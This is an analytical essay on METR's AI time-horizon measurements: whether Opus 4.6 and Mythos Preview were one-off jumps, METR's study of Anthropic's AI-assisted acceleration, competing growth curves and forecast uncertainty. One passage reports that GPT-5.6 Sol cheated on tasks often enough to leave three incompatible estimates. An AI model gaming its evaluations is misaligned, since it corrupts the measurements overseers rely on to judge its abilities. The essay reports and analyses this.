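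If Opus 4.6 marked a shift for the whole industry, GPT-5.3-Codex should have shown it too. With a scatter of 0.6 doublings, the formula favours a one-off jump over an industry-wide shift by nearly five to one, if the two started out equally likely. This is little evidence for or against a shift at Anthropic alone. METR's trend tracks the most capable models, so a single company can raise it as long as that company stays in front.

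The next model to set a record, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, is a fairer test. If Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, was a one-off, the 120-day trend line predicts about 13 hours at Mythos Preview's release date. If Opus 4.6's gain of 0.4 doublings was permanent, the prediction rises to about 17 hours. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours favours a lasting shift over a one-off jump by less than two to one, again assuming a scatter of 0.6 doublings around the trend.

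### Claude Mythos Preview: a step at the top of the suite

METR added an early version of Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026. Its lower bound of 16 hours was almost exactly on the line through the five models up to Opus 4.6, but its interval allowed for a jump of up to 1.8 doublings.

Many people nevertheless took the new point as a sign of runaway progress, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had broken the chart. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus replied that the model had reached the ceiling only at a 50% success rate, and that the suite could still measure plenty of improvement at 80% or 95%. He also objected to extending any exponential indefinitely, giving the example of a baby that doubles its weight in four months but does not keep doubling until college.

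Marcus was right about the room left in the suite, but the 80% horizon makes Mythos look more exceptional. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos's 80% horizon at about four hours. Two months earlier, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. With a doubling time of 120 days, the expected horizon for Mythos was about 1 hour 40 minutes, so it was roughly 1.3 doublings above expectation. The suite also has many more tasks at around four hours than at longer lengths.

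Part of this jump comes from an unusually low starting point. Failures on very short tasks had held down the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6, and removing them raised it to more than two hours in Barry's study for METR. If the starting point were two hours, Mythos would be 0.5 doublings above expectation. An 80% horizon of four hours would also restore the earlier ratio of between four and six, which implies a 50% horizon of 16 to 24 hours. Mythos may have improved mainly in reliability, which raises the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon.

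Most of the models that could have shown whether the step lasted are missing from the TH1.1 series. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June, has three incompatible estimates because it cheated so often. The five-model line gives a time horizon of about 24 hours for mid-June. Under METR's standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate is 1.1 doublings below that, but if METR discards the runs with cheating, it is 1.5 doublings above.

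The table lists the distances for all cases. Each line uses only models that came out before the one in question, and GPT-5.3-Codex is included because it came out at the same time as Opus 4.6.

| Model | Suite | Line fitted to | Line gives | METR's estimate | Distance in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | TH1 | four models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 3 h 13 min | 4 h 49 min | +0.6 |
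| Opus 4.5 | TH1 | three models, up to GPT-5 | 4 h 14 min | 4 h 49 min | +0.2 |
| Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | three models, up to GPT-5 | 8 h 24 min | 5 h 20 min | −0.7 |
| Opus 4.6, first value | TH1.1 | four models, up to Opus 4.5 | 9 h | 14.5 h | +0.7 |
| Opus 4.6, corrected | TH1.1 | four models, up to Opus 4.5 | 9 h | 12 h | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | TH1.1 | four models, up to Opus 4.5 | 9 h | 6.5 h | −0.5 |
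| Mythos Preview | TH1.1 | five models, up to Opus 4.6 | 15.7 h | at least 16 h | 0 or more |

### METR's new suite and the refitted trend

The TH2 update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers only public models, so Anthropic's unreleased models can't have influenced the trend. Faisal relays a report from The Information that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is somewhat shorter than the four months usually quoted for the original chart, but it is little evidence of a new acceleration. It lies between METR's January estimates of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. It also nearly equals the 109 days from the five models up to Opus 4.6, though this is partly a coincidence because the suites and the sets of models differ.

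GPT-6 Astra, with its reported horizon of about a work week, gives the earlier jumps their first test from later in the year. Taking a work week as 40 hours, the three explanations of Opus 4.6 can be extended to Astra's release:

| Explanation of Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, 7 April | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September |
|---|---|---|
| One-off jump, 120-day pace | 13 hours | 30 hours |
| Lasting shift of 0.4 doublings, 120-day pace | 17 hours | 40 hours |
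| Slightly faster growth, 109-day pace | 16 hours | 40 hours |
| METR's estimate | at least 16 hours | about a work week |

The last two explanations give practically the same answer for both dates. The gap between them would take more than three years to grow by one doubling.

Even the one-off jump remains possible, because 30 and 40 hours are only 0.4 doublings apart, which is within the usual scatter, and "about a work week" is imprecise. The result is evidence against a very large step at Mythos, though. If that model's true horizon had been 55 hours, the top of its interval, and the gain had lasted, the frontier would have reached about 130 hours by September with a doubling time of 120 days.

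The earlier models look fairly ordinary against a trend line drawn through Astra. If the line passes through 40 hours on 3 September and doubles every 110 days, Opus 4.6 is 0.2 doublings above it and Opus 4.5 is 0.3 below. However, this calculation combines TH1.1 values with a rounded TH2 value, and the previous change of suite moved Opus 4.5 by more than 0.3 doublings.

The exponential trend also describes only part of the new tests. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, though its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Two grades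 a year apart show improvement, but they are too few to tell a jump from steady growth.

### The same months on other measures

The ECI gives little support for a large jump at Mythos. Marcus cites a graph by Ramez Naam, who writes about technology trends, in which Mythos is not far off the trend. Naam's later article relates ECI scores to time horizons. Among the models METR had measured, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon.

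Epoch AI's rate of 15.5 points a year since April 2024 therefore implies a doubling time of about 118 days at 80% success, close to the pace of METR's series. A real jump of 1.3 doublings should have put Mythos six or seven points above the ECI trend, or about five months ahead. A score near the trend fits better with the smaller jump that remains after adjusting for Opus 4.6's failures on easy tasks. The rule of thumb is rough, though, and a model can improve more on long software tasks than on the ECI's wide range of benchmarks.

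The pattern looks different in cybersecurity, where the UK AI Security Institute first estimated that time horizons double every eight months. It then cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which means about 2.6 doublings a year instead of 1.5. Two later models exceeded both trends. Two models are too few to tell whether growth sped up again or the horizon made a one-off jump, but a lucky measurement is a less plausible explanation for two models than for one.

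Records of real work inside AI companies suggest the opposite. Naam compares OpenAI's data on tasks its employees gave to AI agents with an extrapolation from the ECI and METR's chart. At 80% success, the agents managed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while the extrapolation predicts tasks more than 30 times as long. OpenAI's figure, which Naam had already raised to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests, also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would imply.

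The slow growth could understate the progress, because the length of a real task depends on who estimates it and employees may give harder work to better models. Even so, the slow growth makes it less likely that the jumps on METR's chart reflect a sudden gain in all kinds of work. The jumps may be largely confined to tasks whose answers a computer can check.

### Public and unreleased models at Anthropic

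The best evidence for a lasting change in slope comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 staff and examined benchmark scores of unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys.

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to extracts published by the blogger thezvi, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

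The result depends considerably on which models are included. With public models alone, thezvi concedes, one can argue for a step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but he thinks adding the unreleased models makes that hard to maintain. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an article on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, describes three internal models better than any public one. Including them makes the line about twice as steep from October 2025. Infobae reports that the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a factor of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

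The unreleased models help distinguish faster growth from a lasting shift because they extend the series beyond the supposed step. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic gains 0.9 months on the old trend every month, so it would have been 5.4 months ahead when Mythos Preview came out in April 2026 and 10.8 months ahead in October. A lasting shift of the same size at Mythos would have left it 5.4 months ahead in both months. By October, the two explanations therefore differ by 5.4 months of progress at the old rate. At 1.5 times, the lower end of METR's interval, they differ by only three months, which a few exceptional models could produce.

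Dates could matter too. Companies finish models before they release them, so if a series dates older models by their release and the newest by their completion, the last points appear too early and the line becomes steeper. Dating the newest models two months too early would turn a true factor of about 1.6 into one of 1.9.

Faster progress at Anthropic also doesn't necessarily mean faster growth at the frontier. Naam argues that much of the company's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. Catching up looks like a change of slope at first, but the extra growth ends when the company reaches the frontier, and the change then looks like a level shift. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the faster pace to increased spending and other inputs.

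METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. It also thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, so a one-time improvement could have started the acceleration even if AI assistance has since sustained it. METR gave little weight to informal staff polls in which some employees claimed to work up to 12 times as fast.

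METR's public time horizons haven't grown at anything close to double the earlier pace. If the doubling time had dropped from 120 to 63 days when Opus 4.5 came out, the frontier time horizon would have reached about 120 hours by the release of GPT-6 Astra, roughly three times METR's estimate for that model. Both results can be right, because Astra comes from OpenAI, Anthropic's best models were not public, and the AECI measures something different. But forecasters should not apply the factor of 1.9 directly to the time-horizon trend.

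METR thought growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 25% higher than METR's baseline rate, the factor of 1.9 falls to 1.5. Epoch's series makes this somewhat less worrying, because industry-wide growth was already fast from April 2024, a month after METR's baseline starts. METR also thought the AECI might exaggerate the real improvement, since it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

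Outsiders can check only part of the case. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say how much AI was accelerating the work. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that even those who saw the evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

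The change of slope rests on the AECI scores in the public version, but nobody outside Anthropic can retest the models it has not released. Future releases will provide a check. If Mythos was a lasting step, Anthropic's public models should stay about five months ahead of the old trend. If the pace has doubled, their lead should keep growing by nearly a month every month.

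## Exponential, faster than exponential or levelling off: what the data can distinguish

Growth can also speed up or slow down gradually, with each doubling taking slightly less or more time than the last. Gentle curves in either direction fit METR's data about as well as a straight line does, but their forecasts of when AI will be able to do very long tasks differ by years. A single high point is weak evidence for an upward bend, because the newest model affects a curved fit even more than a straight one.

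### The rival curves

Four formulas cover most of the debate. H(t) is again the time horizon on day t.

- Exponential: H(t) = H(0) · 2^(t/D). Every doubling takes D days.
- Hyperbolic: H(t) = A/(T − t). The horizon doubles each time the remaining time to day T halves, and it becomes infinite on day T.
- Quadratic on the logarithmic scale: log₂ H(t) = a + bt + ct². If c is positive, the doubling time keeps shrinking, but the horizon is finite on every date.
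- Logistic: H(t) = K/(1 + e^(−(t − m)/s)). Growth is almost exponential at first, the horizon reaches half its ceiling K on day m, and then it levels off.

Suppose three models released on days 0, 120 and 240 have horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours. The exponential through them predicts 8 hours for day 360, but the model released that day has a horizon of 16 hours, one doubling above the line. The table shows what each curve predicts for a model released on day 480. Every curve except the old exponential is a least-squares fit to the logarithms of all four horizons.

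| Curve | Sum of squared residuals | Horizon on day 480 |
|---|---|---|
| Old exponential | 1.00 | 16 hours |
| Exponential, refitted | 0.30 | 32 hours |
| Logistic | 0.30 | 32 hours |
| Quadratic | 0.05 | 76 hours |
| Hyperbolic | 0.21 | infinite from day 390 |

The hyperbola has the same number of parameters as the refitted exponential and fits better, yet it makes the horizon infinite 30 days after the outlier, so a good fit to four points is no reason to trust a curve. The logistic can only bend downwards on a logarithmic scale, so fitting it to a high last point raises its ceiling without limit until it coincides with the exponential.

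### METR's comparison and the trouble with ceilings

Kwa and colleagues compared linear, hyperbolic and exponential fits for models released from 2019 to early 2025, and only the exponential fitted well. A rough calculation shows why. The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for o3 in a little over six years. Linear growth between those two models would have put GPT-4 at more than 70 minutes in March 2023, but METR estimated its horizon at about five. A hyperbola through the same two models would become infinite less than a day after o3's release, because the horizon increased 3,300-fold between them.

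That rules out a simple hyperbola, but not gentler kinds of faster-than-exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues also considered a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially. It includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it can never fit worse, but they rejected it because of the risk of overfitting.

METR objected to the logistic for a different reason. It had seen no sign of growth slowing, and the early part of a logistic looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. For example, one made-up curve has an initial doubling time of 114 days and a ceiling of 100 hours, while another has an initial doubling time of 120 days and a ceiling of 1,000 hours.

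| Day | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Exponential, 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 240 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 480 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 16 |
| 720 | 45 | 60 | 64 |
| 960 | 78 | 204 | 256 |
| 1,440 | 98 | 804 | 4,096 |

During the first 480 days, the two logistic curves are never more than 5% apart, which is less than a tenth of a doubling. The five models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 scatter around their fitted line by about 0.3 doublings, so data that noisy could not distinguish the curves. Two and a half years later, one curve is eight times as high as the other.

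### A logistic fit that newer models overtook

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's estimates for 15 frontier models, the last of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. It put the midpoint of growth, where a logistic reaches half its ceiling, at 6 June 2025. METR's estimates for the leading models just before and after that date were about 90 and 110 minutes, so the ceiling must be between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the fit, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on the next suite.

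The fit went wrong mostly because it minimised squared errors in minutes instead of doublings. Its typical error is about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential, but an error of 5 minutes is tiny for GPT-5 and more than seven doublings for GPT-2. The newest models therefore determined nearly the whole curve, and over a single year their horizons happened to rise by roughly equal amounts, as they would in the middle of a logistic. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with METR's exponential is unfair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

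Their second proposal is more interesting. It treats the horizon as a product of two technologies, each with its own logistic:

H = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t)).

Here b is the quality of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning, which counts only for models trained to reason step by step. The γ's are fitted weights. Because the two parts multiply, a new technology can keep growth close to exponential while an older one levels off. In the fit, base models passed their midpoint in November 2024 and reasoning reaches its midpoint in June 2026. Once both have levelled off, growth stops unless a further breakthrough adds a third factor. Ge and colleagues leave others to judge how likely that is.

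METR can test this version's prediction fairly soon. A logistic can at most double after its midpoint, so the two parts together allow less than two further doublings after June 2026. If the horizon keeps doubling every 120 days, it will exceed that limit in February 2027. Ge and colleagues consider both the model and continued exponential growth plausible.

### Four curves in one Bayesian analysis

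The most direct test of whether METR's data can tell the curves apart is a reanalysis by Moss (2026), *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. METR estimates the horizons first and fits the trend afterwards. Moss estimates everything together with item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty. Each AI has an ability and each task has a difficulty and a discrimination, which measures how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones:

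probability of success = σ(discrimination × (ability − difficulty)).

A task's difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human, plus a random deviation because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Ability follows one of four trends over time: a straight line (exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law (which can bend either way), or an S-curve with a ceiling.

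Moss compared four trends using ELPD-LOO, a score computed by predicting each result from the others and adding up the logarithms of the probabilities given to the actual results. The best and worst trends differ by about 6 points. More than a dozen AIs and 228 tasks make roughly 3,000 pairs of AI and task, so the best trend makes each pair's results only about 0.2% more probable on average than the worst does.

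The forecasts differ much more. The table gives the mean dates when each trend reaches 50% horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95% credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals).

| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
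| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic reach one-month tasks 10 months apart and 125-year tasks 31 months apart. Moss appears to use a calendar month of about 730 hours. If a month meant 167 working hours instead, the trend would reach one-month tasks about nine months earlier at his doubling time of 4.3 months.

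The data may contain a weak hint of faster-than-exponential growth. The fitted power law bends upwards, and Moss found no support for one that bends downwards. But the data may contain no information about where such growth would lead. When Moss tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, the data barely changed the range of dates he had assumed at the start.

Moss cautions that his intervals are too narrow because he treats the human times as exact. He also says that the quadratic is a somewhat arbitrary choice, that he did not check how much the results depend on his starting assumptions, and that his main analysis leaves out the oldest models. Kwa replied that most of the curved trends would probably fit the full series badly, but when Moss added the older data, the scores were even closer together, differing by about 3 points.

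Leaving out single results is also a weak test of forecasting. When one of GPT-5's results is missing, its results on all the other tasks still show how able it is, whatever trend is assumed. Predicting all the results of future models, as Epoch AI did with its eight curves, is a harder and more relevant test.

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. He argued that METR calculated them for a task of average difficulty, whereas hard tasks lower the success rate on a randomly chosen task. Kwa answered that METR's curve already includes all the tasks of each length, and Moss withdrew that description of the method. Alexander Barry's Bayesian analysis gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The dispute is mainly about the level of the trend. In Moss's analysis, using a randomly chosen task instead of an average one delays the date when the 80% horizon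 reaches one month by 20 months on the straight line and by 11 on the quadratic.

### An infinite horizon

The best-known argument for faster-than-exponential growth relies on a definition instead of data. If an AI could do every task human experts can, however long, with a success rate of at least 50%, its 50% horizon would be infinite. Because an exponential never becomes infinite, Kwa and colleagues concluded that if anyone ever builds such a system, the long-run trend must be faster than exponential, with the horizon becoming infinite on the system's release date.

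Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's early results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Under this model, the probability of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. Each doubling of the horizon halves the failure rate, so an infinite horizon would require a failure rate of zero, which no finite number of doublings can reach.

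An agent that sometimes fails can have an infinite 50% horizon, but only if its failure rate falls quickly enough as a task goes on. The failure rates must add up to no more than ln 2, or about 0.69, over a task of any length. An agent might manage that by noticing and repairing its own mistakes. The people in METR's tests did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate implies. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant rate would give about 0.4% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord warns that this could simply come from mixing people of different abilities.

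A reader of the blog of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that any real machine is finite, so its time horizon must be finite too. The group replied that exponentials are more common in general but that METR's trend is a special case. Whether horizons can become infinite matters less in practice than it seems, because few forecasts depend on what happens beyond 80,000 hours, a whole working life. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, plain exponential growth with a doubling time of 120 days reaches that length in April 2030.

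The timing of the bend matters far more, and the argument does not establish it. The horizon could grow exponentially until it reaches several years and only then start growing much faster, or it could already be bending upward.

### Shrinking doublings in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder, a system that fully automates coding. It estimates how far more computing power and better algorithms lengthen time horizons, and it accounts for AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors. Its doubling difficulty growth factor sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. Every doubling is equally hard if the factor is 1, but if it is below 1, doublings get easier and the horizon becomes infinite after a finite amount of progress.

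A simplified version on the calendar shows why this parameter has so much influence. If the first doubling takes D days and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, N doublings take

D(1 − r^N)/(1 − r) days.

If the first doubling takes D days and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before, with r below 1, then even infinitely many doublings take only D/(1 − r) days in total. The table starts from a time horizon of 40 hours on 3 September 2026, with a first doubling of 120 days. The target is 125 working years of 2,000 hours each, which is 12.6 doublings away.

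| Each doubling takes | 125 working years reached | Horizon infinite after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | April 2034 | never |
| 5% longer | April 2032 | never |
| the same time | October 2030 | never |
| 5% less time | October 2029 | 6.6 years |
| 10% less time | February 2029 | 3.3 years |
| 20% less time | March 2028 | 1.6 years |

Kwa accepts the infinite-horizon argument but objects that the AI Futures model depends too heavily on this one number. In his January 2026 note for METR, he wrote that the number can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, yet there is little data on it. He repeated the objection in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which presents an alternative model with 8 parameters instead of 33.

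The objection is sound, because more than a year of data would hardly separate two rows of the table that end up a year apart. If the first doubling takes 120 days and each later one takes 5% less time than the one before, four doublings take 445 days instead of 480. The 35-day difference is about a third of a doubling, roughly the ordinary scatter of the models around their line.

But a forecaster who leaves the parameter out and extends a straight line is still assuming that the factor is exactly 1, and the data support that value no better than 0.95. Using a range of values is more honest than choosing either, as long as nobody mistakes the resulting dates for METR measurements.

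### Reasons to expect a slowdown

A factor above 1 is also possible. Kwa and colleagues noted that the computing power used to train leading models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025, and they doubted there was room for many more such increases within five years. Better algorithms can make up for some of the shortfall, and they expected companies to invest more in algorithms as computing power ran short, but they still thought the limits on computing power would slow the growth of the horizon somewhat.

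The faster growth since 2024 may also have a temporary cause. It coincided with more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks, often ones a computer can score, and learns from the outcomes. Companies can scale up this training very quickly while it uses a small share of their computing power, but once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that the gains could be a one-time boost, but on balance they expected such training to keep growth faster than it was from 2019 to 2024.

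They also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed up growth. METR investigated Anthropic and attributed most of the company's recent speed-up to the use of AI in its own research, which gives this some support. A straight line may therefore hide two large effects that cancel out, and the line would bend if either one weakened.

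A slowdown would at first be as hard to detect as an acceleration. If the doubling time rose from 120 to 240 days, a model released 120 days later would be only half a doubling below the old trend line. GPT-5.3-Codex was also half a doubling below the trend line in February 2026, and the next model to set a record was back on it.

### When one high point is evidence of a bend

The five models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 show that one outlier can prove little about the shape of the trend. A quadratic fitted to the first four bends downwards and predicts a time horizon of about five hours at Opus 4.6's release date, less than Opus 4.5 had already achieved. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours is 1.3 doublings above that curve but only 0.4 above the straight line. Including it in the quadratic fit makes the curve almost perfectly straight.

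The coefficient c is −0.27 doublings per 100 days squared without Opus 4.6 and −0.01 with it. The standard error with all five models is 0.15, so the trend could bend in either direction. If Opus 4.6's horizon were 66 hours, the top of its interval, c would be +0.49, but the curve would fit badly and the standard error would grow to 0.39, so c would still not be statistically significant.

Opus 4.6 has a leverage of 0.85 in the quadratic fit, compared with 0.58 in the straight-line fit, so the curve closely follows the newest model's estimate. Barry showed in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that the estimates for the newest models are also the most sensitive to the method of analysis. An error that raises the newest horizons more than the older ones, as METR's regularization mistake did, creates a false upward bend.

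Low points can also mislead. The faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027* had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, the forum user tdko wrote in *tdko's shortform* that this was strong evidence against the curve. The forecast for 2025 failed, since Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes in November. But Mythos Preview reached about four hours in April 2026, a little over three months later than the curve predicted.

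How long it takes to confirm a real bend in the trend depends on the scatter. Suppose growth speeds up steadily, so the doubling time falls from 120 days to 60 over the whole series, and a new frontier model arrives every 90 days. With five models and a scatter of 0.3 doublings, the expected bend is only 1.2 standard errors from zero. It takes eight models, or 21 months, to get past two standard errors. With a scatter of 0.6, it takes twelve models, or almost three years.

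Until then, a forecaster can only shift the odds between the curves. Suppose a gentle upward curve predicts that the next model's horizon will be 0.3 doublings above the old line, and it is one doubling above. If the typical error is 0.6 doublings, the odds in favour of the upward curve double. If the model's horizon is as uncertain as that of Opus 4.6, the odds rise by only about a third.

A high point deserves more weight if the preceding models were already moving from below the trend line to above it, if other benchmarks jumped at the same time, and if the result holds up under other ways of fitting the success curve. It also helps to plot the AIs' estimated abilities instead of their horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian suggest, because a stretch of equally hard tasks bends only the horizon trend.

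Later models provide the best test, and a forecaster should switch to an upward curve only if those models land further and further above the old line.

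## How uncertainty grows when a short series is projected forward

A forecaster who has chosen a straight line must still decide whether to start the projection from the fitted line or from the newest model. Starting from the fitted line implies that if the newest model is unusually high, the next one should fall back toward the trend. The two choices reflect different views of how progress happens, and they give different forecasts and very different margins of error.

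### A fixed trend and a random walk

Let y(t) again be log₂ of the time horizon, with t now counting equal steps, such as one new model every 90 days. A fixed trend with noise is

y(t) = a + μt + e(t),

where μ is the growth per step in doublings and e(t) is a random deviation that affects only that model. A random walk with drift is

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where n(t) is a random shock added to the ordinary growth. Each step builds on the previous value, so the shocks accumulate. After t steps, the level is y(0) + μt plus the sum of all the shocks so far. A fixed trend therefore treats every outlier as a one-off jump, and a random walk treats every outlier as a lasting shift.

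Suppose a new model is released every 90 days, and all the earlier models fall exactly on a line, but the newest is one doubling above it. The table shows how many doublings the outlier adds to the forecasts when the forecaster includes it in re-estimating the growth rate.

| Models in the series | Method | 90 days later | 360 days later | 720 days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fixed trend, least squares | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
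| 5 | Random walk | 1.25 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | Fixed trend, least squares | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | Random walk | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Collecting more data does not bring the forecasts of a fixed trend and a random walk closer together when one model is an outlier. With five models, the forecasts differ only moderately, because the outlier pulls the fixed trend's least-squares line most of the way towards itself. With twenty, the outlier barely moves that line, but the random walk still includes the whole jump in every later forecast.

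### A growth rate from two models

The natural estimate of a random walk's drift μ is the average of the past steps. Adding up the steps cancels every value between the first and the last, so the average is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps.

The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. That is 3.58 doublings in 346 days, or a doubling time of 97 days. This calculation uses only the first and last models, so the horizons of the three in between don't affect it. If Opus 4.6's horizon were 5 hours, the doubling time would be 149 days, and if it were 66 hours, the doubling time would be 57 days. Least squares gave 154 and 70 days for the same two cases.

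An error in the horizon of Opus 4.6 affects both the random walk's growth rate and its starting point. The random walk reaches 167 hours in February 2027 if it starts from the central estimate, at the end of February 2028 if it starts from 5 hours, and in April 2026 if it starts from 66 hours. METR's correction of March 2026 lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6, and that change alone lengthens the random walk's doubling time from 90 to 97 days.

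### Farmer and Lafond's test on 53 technologies

A random walk still did well in the largest relevant test. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used it to forecast the costs of technologies ranging from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and Japanese beer. They collected yearly figures for 66 technologies, often covering only 15 or 20 years. They dropped 13 of these, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount.

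For each technology, "How predictable is technological progress?" treats a past year as the present, estimates the drift from the five most recent yearly changes, and forecasts every later year for which there is data. It then moves forward one year and repeats the process. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less.

The expected error follows from two sources. Let m be the number of past steps used and τ the number of steps ahead, and let K be the standard deviation of the shocks. Then:

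- The future shocks add up. Each has variance K², so τ of them have variance K²τ.
- The estimated drift is an average of m noisy steps, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies this variance by τ², giving K²τ²/m.

The total variance is K²(τ + τ²/m), where τ is the length of the forecast and m is the length of the data series. The second term comes from uncertainty about the growth rate. It equals the first when τ = m and exceeds it for longer forecasts.

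Forecasters also have to estimate K from the same few steps. This makes the average squared error, measured in units of the estimated K, larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). The factor is 3 for four steps and 1.1 for twenty, and the formula does not hold for three steps or fewer.

The errors grew with τ much as the formula predicts, although the average squared error was about twice what independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond also varied m and found that longer histories gave smaller errors. They show this for up to 16 steps, and extending the test to 35 steps, for which only five technologies had enough data, gave similar results. At long range, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast, but the bias was not statistically significant for forecasts of up to 11 years.

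These results are probably somewhat too favourable, because Farmer and Lafond used each complete series to decide which technologies were improving. A forecaster at the time could not have known which would keep improving.

### Four steps and twenty

In a hypothetical series, a new model arrives every 90 days, the horizon grows by an average of 0.75 doublings per step, and the estimated K is 0.5 doublings. The newest model has a horizon of 12 hours. The table gives the half-width of the 95% prediction interval, allowing for the uncertainty in K.

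| Past steps used | 90 days ahead | 360 days ahead | 720 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±1.8 doublings | ±4.5 | ±7.8 |
| 20 | ±1.1 doublings | ±2.3 | ±3.5 |
| Expected gain | 0.75 | 3 | 6 |

The central forecast after 720 days is 768 hours whether it is based on twenty steps or four. With twenty steps, the interval runs from 68 to about 8,700 hours, or from under two working weeks to more than four working years. With four, it runs from 3.5 to 170,000 hours, so the forecaster could not rule out that the horizon would shrink.

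When the forecast is based on four past steps, two-thirds of its variance comes from uncertainty about the drift. With twenty past steps, the drift contributes less than a third, and most of the variance comes from future shocks, which no amount of past data would remove.

Farmer and Lafond based their solar panel forecast on a long record of 33 yearly price changes. Prices fell by an average of about 10% a year, with a K of 0.15 in natural logarithms. Their central forecast for 2030 was less than a fifth of the 2013 price, but they still put the chance of a price above the 2013 level at about 5%.

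The steps between the five models up to Opus 4.6 are uneven, but the same formula works if τ and m are measured in days. The table compares forecasts for 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

| Method | Doubling time | Central forecast | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend, least squares | 109 days | 40 hours | 12–134 hours |
| Random walk | 97 days | 54 hours | 5–610 hours |

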